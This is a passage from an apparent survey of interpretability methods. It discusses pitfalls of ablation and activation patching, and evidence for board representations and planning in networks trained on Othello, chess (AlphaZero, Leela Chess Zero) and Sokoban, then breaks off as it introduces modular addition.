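Removing an attention head can also change what other heads do. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When these were removed, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name instead. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation between whole attention layers, even in language models trained without dropout, a method that might teach a network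 to cope with missing parts.

Removing groups of components helps, as does holding the later layers at their original values, so that they can't respond to the loss.

**The edit may target the wrong unit.** Neuroscientists look for a *double dissociation*, in which one lesion impairs task A and spares task B while another does the reverse. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for one in small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. One task was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and another was to report the stronger of two stimuli. In networks whose units used the smooth tanh function, removing the units that seemed most specialised gave a dissociation score of 0.00, because each removal damaged both tasks.

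The researchers then searched for groups of directions instead of units. Removing these gave scores of 0.37 when the directions had to be perpendicular and 0.47 when they didn't. The two tasks were largely separable, but every unit took part in both. The failure to find "regulatory" heads in Geneformer could have a similar explanation, since gene regulation may not be divided up by head.

**The edit may push activations out of their normal range.** Zeroing part of a network can do this, as can setting a feature to 30 when it varies between 0 and 3 in real cells. It is safer to use values from real inputs and increase the edit gradually. An effect that appears within the normal range and grows steadily is easier to interpret than one that appears suddenly at ten times the normal maximum.

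Random edits of equal size don't fully control for general disruption. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction mostly misses those that the later layers depend on, so adding it may do little damage even when it is just as long. General disruption could therefore explain part of the difference between real and random directions when Lu and colleagues steered RumiFold. Adding the direction for a different real function, scaled to the same length, would be a stricter comparison.

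**Patching may activate a dormant pathway.** Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a subtler failure that can occur when researchers patch one direction instead of a whole set of activations. Two activations, *a* and *b*, are enough to produce it. Suppose *a* is 1 when GATA1 is active and −1 when it isn't, but no later layer uses *a*. Later layers use *b*, but *b* is 0 for every real cell. A probe would pick up GATA1 activity perfectly from *a*, even though the network doesn't use that information.

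Now a researcher patches the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2, copying its value from a cell *s* = (1, 0) with active GATA1 into a cell *x* = (−1, 0) without:

*x*′ = *x* + ((*s* − *x*) · *v*)*v* = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The patch has changed *b* from 0 to 1, and the output changes with it. The direction *v* combines a direction that carries information about GATA1 activity, but has no effect on the output, with a second direction that does affect the output and never carries that information. From the patch result, the researcher might wrongly conclude that *v* is where the network stores GATA1 activity.

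Patching both activations in full exposes the mistake, because it gives (1, 0), which leaves *b* at 0 and the output unchanged. So it is a warning sign when patching one direction works better than patching everything. Researchers can also split the direction into the part that later layers use and the part they don't, then patch only the first. Here that doesn't change the output, because *b* is 0 in both cells.

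Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 when it chose between names and when it recalled facts. The danger is greatest when a computer searches for the direction that best produces the predicted change, because the search favors this kind of combination. In a published reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that reasonable explanations can count as illusions under the proposed definition, and that the GPT-2 examples result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

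### From use to causal role

Even an intervention that avoids all these problems does not show what the edited component does. Suppose an early head in a single-cell model detects GATA1 activity. A second head copies the result to the position of a haemoglobin gene, and a perceptron there raises the gene's predicted expression. Lowering the signal at any of these three components would lower the haemoglobin prediction without changing the predictions for unrelated genes. All three would therefore pass the four-step test, so the test cannot distinguish detecting GATA1 from copying the signal or setting the prediction.

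To tell them apart, researchers have to find out what each component responds to and what it passes on. They could change the activity of GATA1 in the input while holding the first head at its old value. If the second head no longer responds, it gets its information from the first. The path patching that Nainani and colleagues used on ESM-2 works on a similar principle. A more complete account would require testing every step between the input and the prediction in this way.

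## The Othello board and the dispute over how it is computed

An Othello game starts with four discs in the middle of the board. In the layout that Li and colleagues used, Black has D4 and E5, and White has D5 and E4. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc between the new disc and another of the player's discs. If Black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5, so it turns black. White can reply with C6, which traps D5 between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. If White replies with C4 instead, D4 turns white and D5 stays black.

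The network receives only a list of moves, such as "C5, C6" or "C5, C4". D5 never appears in these lists because the four middle squares are full from the start. Its colour can still change many times in a game, so the network can only get it by computing it from moves on other squares.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one on 20 million games of random legal moves and the other on a much smaller set of championship games. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games and 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Most later work examines the network trained on random games, so "the Othello network" here refers to that one.

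A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was wrong at least 20.4% of the time on the trained network, not much better than 26.7% on an untrained one. A nonlinear probe reduced the error to 1.7% on the trained network but was still wrong at least 25.4% of the time on the untrained one, so it wasn't computing the board itself from a scrambled list of moves.

To test whether the network uses the board, the researchers chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a different state for it:

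*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board. They had to repeat the edit in each of the following layers. In one example where they edited a single layer, the next layer restored the original disc, since it could still draw on information that the edit hadn't touched.

The rules of Othello determine in advance what the network should predict after an edit. If the edited board has *N* legal moves, they should be the network's top *N* predictions. The researchers counted every illegal move in the top *N* and every legal move missing from it, so each mistake counts twice. Over 1,000 positions, the edits lowered the average count from 2.68 to 0.12, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the count fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the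 right moves for these boards, because they never occurred in training.

These baselines were measured with unedited activations, not with random edits of the same size. That matters less here than it did for the protein and single-cell models, because a random edit would be very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a particular altered board.

### Mine and yours

Linear probes failed to recover the board, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents it nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues showed that linear probes work when they are trained to classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when *mt* = 1 and white when *mt* = −1. No weighted sum of *m* and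 *t* separates these two cases, so a linear probe can't recover colours from a network that stores *m* and *t* separately. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer that can combine them.

Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for linear probes on the colours and 98.7% for nonlinear ones. In hindsight, labelling discs as "mine" or "yours" suits the task. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whatever their colour, so one set of rules works for both players.

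The linear code also made the edits simpler. Adding a fixed multiple of the "mine" direction at each layer was enough to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, and the average error count fell from 2.72 to 0.10. An edit this simple is more convincing than adjusting the activations by repeated optimisation, which has more freedom to produce the desired output in an unnatural way.

The network also doesn't seem to contain a second linear representation of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) erased the directions that a probe used in the sixth of the eight layers, then trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to chance.

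### A baseline that never flips a disc

A probe could score well on the board without any information about flips, because many discs still have the colour they started with. Garg tests this in *How High Is 0.6?* with a baseline that receives the time of each move and which player made it, but never flips a disc. It is right about 80% of the time across all squares, including the empty ones, which are easy, but only 64% of the time on occupied squares.

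The last column gives the share of the headroom above this baseline that each probe recovers.

| Probe | Accuracy | Baseline | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.74 | 0.80 | −30% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 0.89 | 0.80 | 45% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 0.99 | 0.81 | 92% |

The linear probe for colours is less accurate than a record of who played where. Li and colleagues' linear probes had more training data but reached 79.6% at best, no better than that record. In contrast, the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovers nearly everything that flipping adds to the record.

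Garg also gave linear probes both the baseline's information and the network's activations. Adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.001 for colours but raised it from 0.81 to 0.99 for "mine" and "yours". The improvement for "mine" and "yours" shows that a linear probe can read the results of the flips from the activations.

Garg notes that a baseline that guessed at likely flips would score higher and leave less for the probe to recover. But Garg's probes were trained on fewer positions than the original ones, which if anything makes the network look worse. The baseline would have to improve a great deal to explain an accuracy of 0.99.

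### Why the network can't replay the game

Eight layers are too few to replay a long game move by move. A transformer processes all the moves in parallel, and at each layer an attention head can read from earlier positions only what the previous layers have computed there. If the board after move 19 is complete at the end of the fifth layer, the computation for move 20 can read it in the sixth layer at the earliest, and the computation for move 21 can read the updated board only in the seventh. The network must therefore compute most of each board from the list of moves in fewer steps than one per move.

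Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares players have used, and that a probe can then tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. The linear probe for which player owns each disc doesn't reach 99% accuracy until around the middle of the network.

The researchers also found a direction for discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting it for one of those discs made the network predict moves as if the flip hadn't happened, and lowered the average error count from 1.69 to 0.49. They regard this as only a hint about how the network computes the board, because it doesn't explain how the network detects the flips.

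### One local rule at work

A 2024 investigation, which Singh and colleagues summarise and extend, proposed that the network combines many local rules, each covering a few squares. In one of its examples, a single neuron in the second layer pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just played A4.

The line from A4 to D4 shows what the rule does. If Black has just played A4, it is White's turn, so black discs are "yours" and white discs are "mine".

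| B4, C4, D4 before the move | B4, C4, D4 after the move | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| White, white, black | Black, black, black | Right about all three |
| White, black, white | Black, black, white | Wrong about D4 |
| Black, white, white | Black, white, white | Wrong about C4 and D4 |

In the first row, A4 and D4 trap the two white discs and the rule gives the correct result. In the second, A4 and C4 trap only B4, so D4 stays white. In the third, B4 is already black, so A4 traps nothing in this stretch of the line and must be legal because it traps discs in another direction. The rule checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not who owns them, so it still pushes all three squares towards "yours", and other rules have to outweigh its mistakes.

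The rule needs only the latest move and the occupied squares, both of which are available after the first layer. It doesn't depend on an earlier board, so a set of such rules could find the owners of most squares within a few layers.

The same investigation found neurons later in the network that respond to patterns that make a particular move legal. One of these might be active when C7 is empty, D6 is "yours" and E5 is "mine". C7 is then legal because playing there traps D6, as in the earlier example that separated the four claims.

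### Searching for rules automatically

Singh and colleagues looked for such neurons systematically. For each neuron they trained a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the state of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The trees fitted fewer neurons well in the earlier layers, where the network computes who owns the discs.

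A neuron can fit a rule without affecting the output, so the researchers also intervened on the neurons. The network stayed accurate when they replaced the well-fitted neurons with their trees' predictions, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons or fixed them at their averages. So the trees preserve most of what the rest of the network uses from these neurons.

They then tested whether the neurons had the specific roles the trees described. For each of the 60 playable squares, they picked two traps that would make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They silenced the neurons whose trees responded to one trap, then compared positions where only that trap made the move legal with positions where only the other did.

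The probability of the legal move fell by 0.057 on average in the first set and by 0.031 in the second. Silencing the neurons did about half as much damage where their trap was absent, so they are partly specific to it. The result was clearer for the 48 squares further from the centre. On those squares, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases with the targeted trap and 8% with the other. The paper's headline figure, a five- to tenfold difference, matches its counts of the very largest drops on these outer squares, not the average drop.

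In about two thirds of the cases with the targeted trap, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms also predict legal moves. Their trees may miss longer rules, or computations spread over many neurons. They cite 2025 work by Jim Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones. No rule about a single neuron would capture these circuits.

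Finding hundreds of local rules doesn't by itself show that the network lacks a systematic algorithm. A short program can check each empty square for a trap in each of eight directions. A network that makes all those checks at once, with different neurons for different squares, will look like a long list of unrelated rules even though the short program describes them all. A better test is whether the rules cover every square and direction in the same way, and whether each is exact. The A4 rule isn't exact, which counts against a simple program for working out who owns the discs, but the neurons that detect traps are closer to such a program.

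### Moves before the board

Under both proposals, the network could compute the whole board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this order. At each layer, they read the board with their linear probes and applied the network's final output step to the same activations to see which moves the network would already predict.

In the first half of the game, the correct board usually appeared in an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves increasingly appeared first. This remained true when the researchers required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal. By the standard set out earlier, this is evidence against the claim that the network always works out the whole board first. It isn't conclusive, because the board might already be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

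The network still uses the board late in the game. Edits made after move 30 lowered the average error count from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that at this stage a simple rule such as "empty and surrounded" may supply a first guess, which the later layers refine using the board.

### Different moves, same board

Two different openings can lead to the same board, and a network that chose its moves only from the board would treat them alike. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds two tests on this idea, neither of which requires looking inside the network. The *compression* test takes two lists of moves that reach the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes two lists that reach different states and checks whether the network finds the continuations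 that are legal after only one of them.

They test whole continuations because legal next moves can be very weak evidence. They describe a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the grid, makes a legal choice in more than 99% of states, because the columns are rarely full.

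They applied the tests to networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. For the network trained on shortest routes, nearly all the predicted turns were legal and a linear probe found the current intersection 91% of the time, but the network scored only 0.10 out of 1 on compression. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it rated lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. Replacing 10% reduced the share to 6%. A good probe score for location therefore did not guarantee that the network had a consistent map.

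The Othello network trained on random games did well on both tests and kept producing nearly perfect games when the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. The network trained on championship games did poorly on both tests. It failed to group most pairs of openings that led to the same board, and it broke down as soon as it faced unexpected moves.

Vafa and colleagues say that the older tests rated the two networks similarly, but Li and colleagues' figures show a gap. The championship network made illegal moves 5.17% of the time, against 0.01% for the other network, and its nonlinear probe error was 9.4%, against 1.7%. Its low scores on the newer tests may also overstate its flaws. Those tests treat a move as ruled out if the network gives it a probability below a threshold, and a network that imitates experts should give a low probability to a legal blunder. The network's breakdown after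 unexpected moves is harder to explain in this way.

### What the networks generalise from

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests what a trained network learns next. The researchers gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on a small number of labelled games. A network that generalises from the board should give the same label to different games that reach the same board. Over many sets of labels, it should also give different boards different labels.

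They ran a similar test on a transformer trained to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, the formula that best described its answers was physically meaningless and differed for each sample of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, distances and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

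The Othello results were also poor. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without that training, given only the labelled games, scored 0.71 and 0.84. In four other designs, training on Othello improved the first score in all four, but the second score fell.

The networks seemed to generalise from the set of legal moves instead. They treated different boards more alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. A network trained to output the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

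This result doesn't contradict the editing experiments. Vafa and colleagues trained their own networks, whose top predictions were legal only about 90% of the time, so their results may not carry over to the network that Li and colleagues studied. The further training also changes the weights, and it can draw on anything in the activations. A network that represents the board and uses it to find legal moves can also represent the order of the moves and the list of legal moves, either of which might be easier to map to a new label. The result does count against a broader reading of "world model", in which a network that represents the board will use it for any new question about the game.

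### Which claims Othello supports

The evidence for the first two claims is strong for the network trained on random games. A linear probe reads the board far better than a baseline without flips, and editing the board changes the predicted moves as the rules require, even for boards that no game could reach. The second claim covers only the task of predicting legal moves, and it doesn't rule out other ways the network could reach the same prediction.

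The claim about causal roles has partial support. Silencing the neurons for one trap affects moves that depend on that trap more than it affects other moves, but the effect is incomplete and concerns groups of neurons. Researchers have individual rules and pieces of circuits for working out who owns each disc, but no full account of how they fit together.

No specific algorithm has comparable support. The network has too few layers to replay the whole game, and the late-game results count against the idea that it always works out the board first. The proposal that it uses many local rules fits the individual neurons, but agreement with the true board can't confirm this, because any method that works would produce the same board. The network's mistakes might be more informative. If it relies on rules like the one for A4, its rare illegal moves should cluster in positions where several rules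 favor the wrong answer for the same square, and researchers could list those positions before checking what the network predicts.

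## Testing game-playing networks for planning

The Othello network only has to find legal moves, and the current board is enough for that. Playing to win is harder, because a good move depends on the opponent's reply and on what the player can do afterwards. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of planning in networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban. Planning here means working out later moves and using them to choose the next one.

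### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A separate procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before the program moves. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied the network without the search.

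The researchers tested which human chess concepts a linear probe could decode from AlphaZero. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with handwritten formulas for features such as king safety, mobility and threats. They programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether the position contains a fork. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they trained probes on all 20 layers at many stages of AlphaZero's training. As controls, they trained the same probes on the raw input and on random target values.

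Early in training, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. They began to improve substantially after 16,000 training steps, and by 64,000 steps they reached an *R*² above 0.75 from the tenth layer. Many other concepts became easier to decode starting at about 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results.

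One result suggested planning. Probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and their accuracy increased from layer to layer. McGrath and colleagues infer from this that the network looks at least one move ahead.

Stockfish's score is a weaker ground truth than the Othello board because it is a formula for judging positions, and strong players and engines differ in those judgements. A probe's error may therefore reflect a real difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Among the most extreme errors, White could capture Black's queen in all 12 cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did. Stockfish's formula does not need to account for a half-finished exchange of queens, because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the coming capture.

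McGrath and colleagues state that their method measures correlation, not causation. The network might compute something that only accompanies a concept in human games, and testing the probe on more human games wouldn't reveal this. Intervening on the position is difficult because chess concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so one edit changes two concepts. The researchers also considered editing the activations, but worried that this might push the activations out of their normal range. The study therefore doesn't show that any of these concepts affects AlphaZero's moves. A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for concepts that humans lack and tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn them.

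### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, made a stronger claim and tested it by intervention. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, and again used only the network that proposes moves. This network is a 15-layer transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores at a particular square.

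In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

Most positions don't require any look-ahead, so the researchers filtered 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess:

1. They kept puzzles in which Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%.
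2. They dropped those in which a much smaller network gave any of these moves more than 10%.
3. They required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one clear line of play.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. The researchers made a small change to each board, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the solution for Leela but barely affected the small network's output. They patched activations from the changed board into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability.

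In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than this one, the first move's landing square and the changed square, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. In earlier layers the changed square mattered most, and in the last layers the first move's landing square did.

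L12H12, an attention head in layer 12, seems to carry the information between these squares. It often copies from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square, from h4 to g6 in the example. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

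Other heads have attention patterns that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, the rook heads could compute what a rook on h4 would attack. The researchers blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of its landing square, except to the square the piece came from. In 60% of the puzzles with more than three moves, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

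Finally, a probe could read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

This is good evidence that Leela uses information about a future move in these puzzles, because the solution determined in advance which square should matter. It is weaker evidence that Leela plays out the moves in order, since a network that had learned a single pattern, a knight sacrifice that opens a line for the rook, would also need information about h4. The results for the piece heads are harder to explain this way because they concern what the rook could do once it reaches h4.

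Jenner and colleagues say they can't describe how Leela implements look-ahead and haven't tested whether it compares different lines. Their filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining 17%, where zeroing the one weight in L12H12 mattered less than zeroing all the others.

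### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In pattern 112, the first move and the reply land on the same square, and the third move lands on a different one. Head L12H12 mattered most for this pattern. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

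The same dependence appeared later in the line. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in the pattern 11223, where the fourth move lands on the same square as the third, but hardly any in 11233. The effect was small for the seventh move, and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism for several future moves, since similar patterns produced similar effects at different points in the line.

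To see whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz searched four million puzzles for positions where the network gave two first moves at least 30% probability each. Only about 600 met all the conditions. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the log odds of the other line's first move. But when two moves share most of the probability, lowering one almost automatically raises the other. The result suggests that Leela uses information about both lines, but the same result would occur whether or not Leela compares them.

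In both studies, patching the squares of the opponent's replies had little effect, although Cruz could decode those replies with probes. That is surprising if the network simulates the game move by move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

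### Correct solutions that Leela doesn't play

Jenner used only puzzles that Leela solved. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that it failed. They applied the network's output step to each layer's activations, as Nanda and colleagues had done for Othello. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. With Jenner's difficulty filters, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

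Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests to check whether look-ahead had failed in these positions. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Zeroing the same weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Probes read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than before, but the network seemed to use the same mechanism.

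In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still ranked first after the last layer's attention heads, so the change came from the perceptron that follows them. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, while the move Leela finally ranked first was usually a quiet one. Yet in 97% of cases, the network's own estimate of the winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it ranked first.

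Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play. They steered the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger increase than steering in random directions produced.

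With the edit, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so the edit did more than let through solutions Leela had already found. Puzzle solutions are often aggressive, so a more aggressive network will solve more of them for that reason alone. The evidence that safe play causes the failures is weaker than the evidence that look-ahead continues during them, and Sandmann and colleagues say they have no precise account of how the preference for safe play works.

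The last layer is not generally harmful either. When the researchers had the layers play against one another, moves read from the second-to-last layer earned a rating of 1670, compared with 2268 for the full network.

### From computing a solution to explaining a move

Forgotten puzzles show that a network can compute something that doesn't explain its move. Suppose, for simplicity, that contributions to the log odds of a sacrifice add up, and that look-ahead contributes 1.5 in each of two positions.

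| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of look-ahead | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Contribution of everything else | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Probability of the sacrifice | 62% | 27% |
| Probability without look-ahead | 27% | 8% |

Removing look-ahead lowers the log odds of the sacrifice by 1.5 in both positions, so a patching experiment would give the same result for each. If there is only one other plausible move, Leela plays the sacrifice in A because of look-ahead. In B it plays the other move, and look-ahead explains only why the sacrifice had a probability of 27% instead of 8%.

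To explain a particular move, researchers therefore need to know whether removing the mechanism would change the choice, and what else contributes to it. They can't learn either from an average fall in log odds. Sandmann and colleagues report a figure relevant to the first question, for forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move ranked first one layer before the end. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 displaced that move in 29.9% of these puzzles. The same calculation for the final output on solved puzzles would show how often zeroing this weight changes the move Leela plays.

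The gap also matters for prediction. About a fifth of the forgotten puzzles, or nearly 2,000, were checkmates in two, which someone who had read about Leela's look-ahead might expect it always to find. But Jenner and colleagues claimed only that Leela looks ahead in certain positions.

The training objective doesn't explain the failures. Leela learns to imitate the results of its own search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution.

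### Editing plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, with rewards for success and no built-in simulator. The network has three layers, runs through them three times before each action, and keeps separate activations for every square of the grid.

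Bush and colleagues define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating their consequences, and letting the result influence what the agent does. They trained some probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and others to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The correct answers came from the agent's later moves, so these probes tested the activations against the network's own behaviour, whereas the Othello probes tested activations against a fact about the game.

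The probes did far better on the activations than on the raw grid. Their predictions usually combined into connected routes from boxes to targets, and became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and an arrow to the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

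| Edited plan | Layer | Success with probe directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's route | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's route | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random results had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the averages make the comparison look more precise than it is. But the probe directions did better than the random ones in every layer, and they redirected the agent for a whole level, whereas the Leela experiments changed only the probability of one move. This is strong evidence that the agent uses its plan.

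Bush and colleagues also watched the decoded plans develop. Routes seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. This evidence, which they call qualitative, suggests bidirectional search but doesn't show which operations in the network carry it out.

### Reading the algorithm from the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found those operations in a network of the same design, as they report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. In many channels, a high number has a simple meaning, such as that a box on that square will go right. The researchers could read the plan from 59 of the 96 channels without a probe.

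They then examined the weights that connect these channels from one step to the next. If a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 5, the plan must assign the move "right" to squares 1 to 4.

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the level activate "right" near the box and near the target, say on squares 1 and 4.
2. One set of weights extends the plan forwards, from square 1 to square 2. Another extends it backwards, from square 4 to square 3, and the two parts meet.
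3. Negative signals stop the plan from running on past the target.
4. If there is a wall in the way, it produces negative values, which the same weights carry back along the route. This erases the last few steps and lets another route develop.
5. If two routes need different directions on the same square, each direction weakens the other until only the stronger is left.

The researchers checked several of these steps by intervention. In a level with two equally good routes, one quickly suppressed the other, but both stayed active when the researchers zeroed the weights between the two directions. They also made the weights that extend plans 1.4 times as strong, which let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids. They would probably not have thought of this change if their description of the algorithm had been badly wrong.

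Erasing the memory of the 59 plan channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-plan channels. Taufeeque and colleagues also found channels that extract the next action from the plan, and editing these changed what the agent did in about 99% of cases. These results provide much of the evidence linking plan to action that is missing for Leela.

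They argue that earlier probes found a representation that predicts the agent's moves but doesn't cause them. Their figures only partly support this. Editing the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, and editing with a box probe changed it in 82.5%, a difference within the margins of error. The gap was much larger for the agent's own movement, at 53.2% against 20.7%.

This is the only one of these studies that identifies an algorithm. Its best evidence is the network's weights, which are the same for every game level, and interventions that had the predicted effects. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other trained networks. They call the work partial, and 21 channels still have no clear meaning. A stricter test would be to write the described steps as a program and compare its plans with the network's on new levels.

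The weights also show why the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes. The routes grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one usually connects box and target first and then suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer route. They found no sign that the plan channels record length, though an observer who saw only the agent's behaviour might conclude that it compares the routes' lengths.

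## Telling apart algorithms that share a geometry

In the Sokoban network, researchers worked out one algorithm and then tested whether the network ran it. Modular addition allows a stricter comparison because researchers have described two algorithms for it that start from the same representation and give the same answers, but differ only in the steps between.

The network receives two numbers *a* and *b*, both smaller than some modulus *p*. It scores every possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* modulo *p* and picks the one with the highest score. Modulo 12, for example, 10 + 3 and 7 + 6 both give 1, as on a clock. Each number enters the network as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3.

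During training, the network learns a set of activations for each number, called its embedding. These often place the numbers on circles:

*E*ₐ = (cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*.

The whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. On an ordinary clock face *k* is 1, and each number is 30° further round than the one before. If *k* is 5, each number is 150° further round, so the order around the circle becomes 0, 5, 10, 3, 8 and so on.

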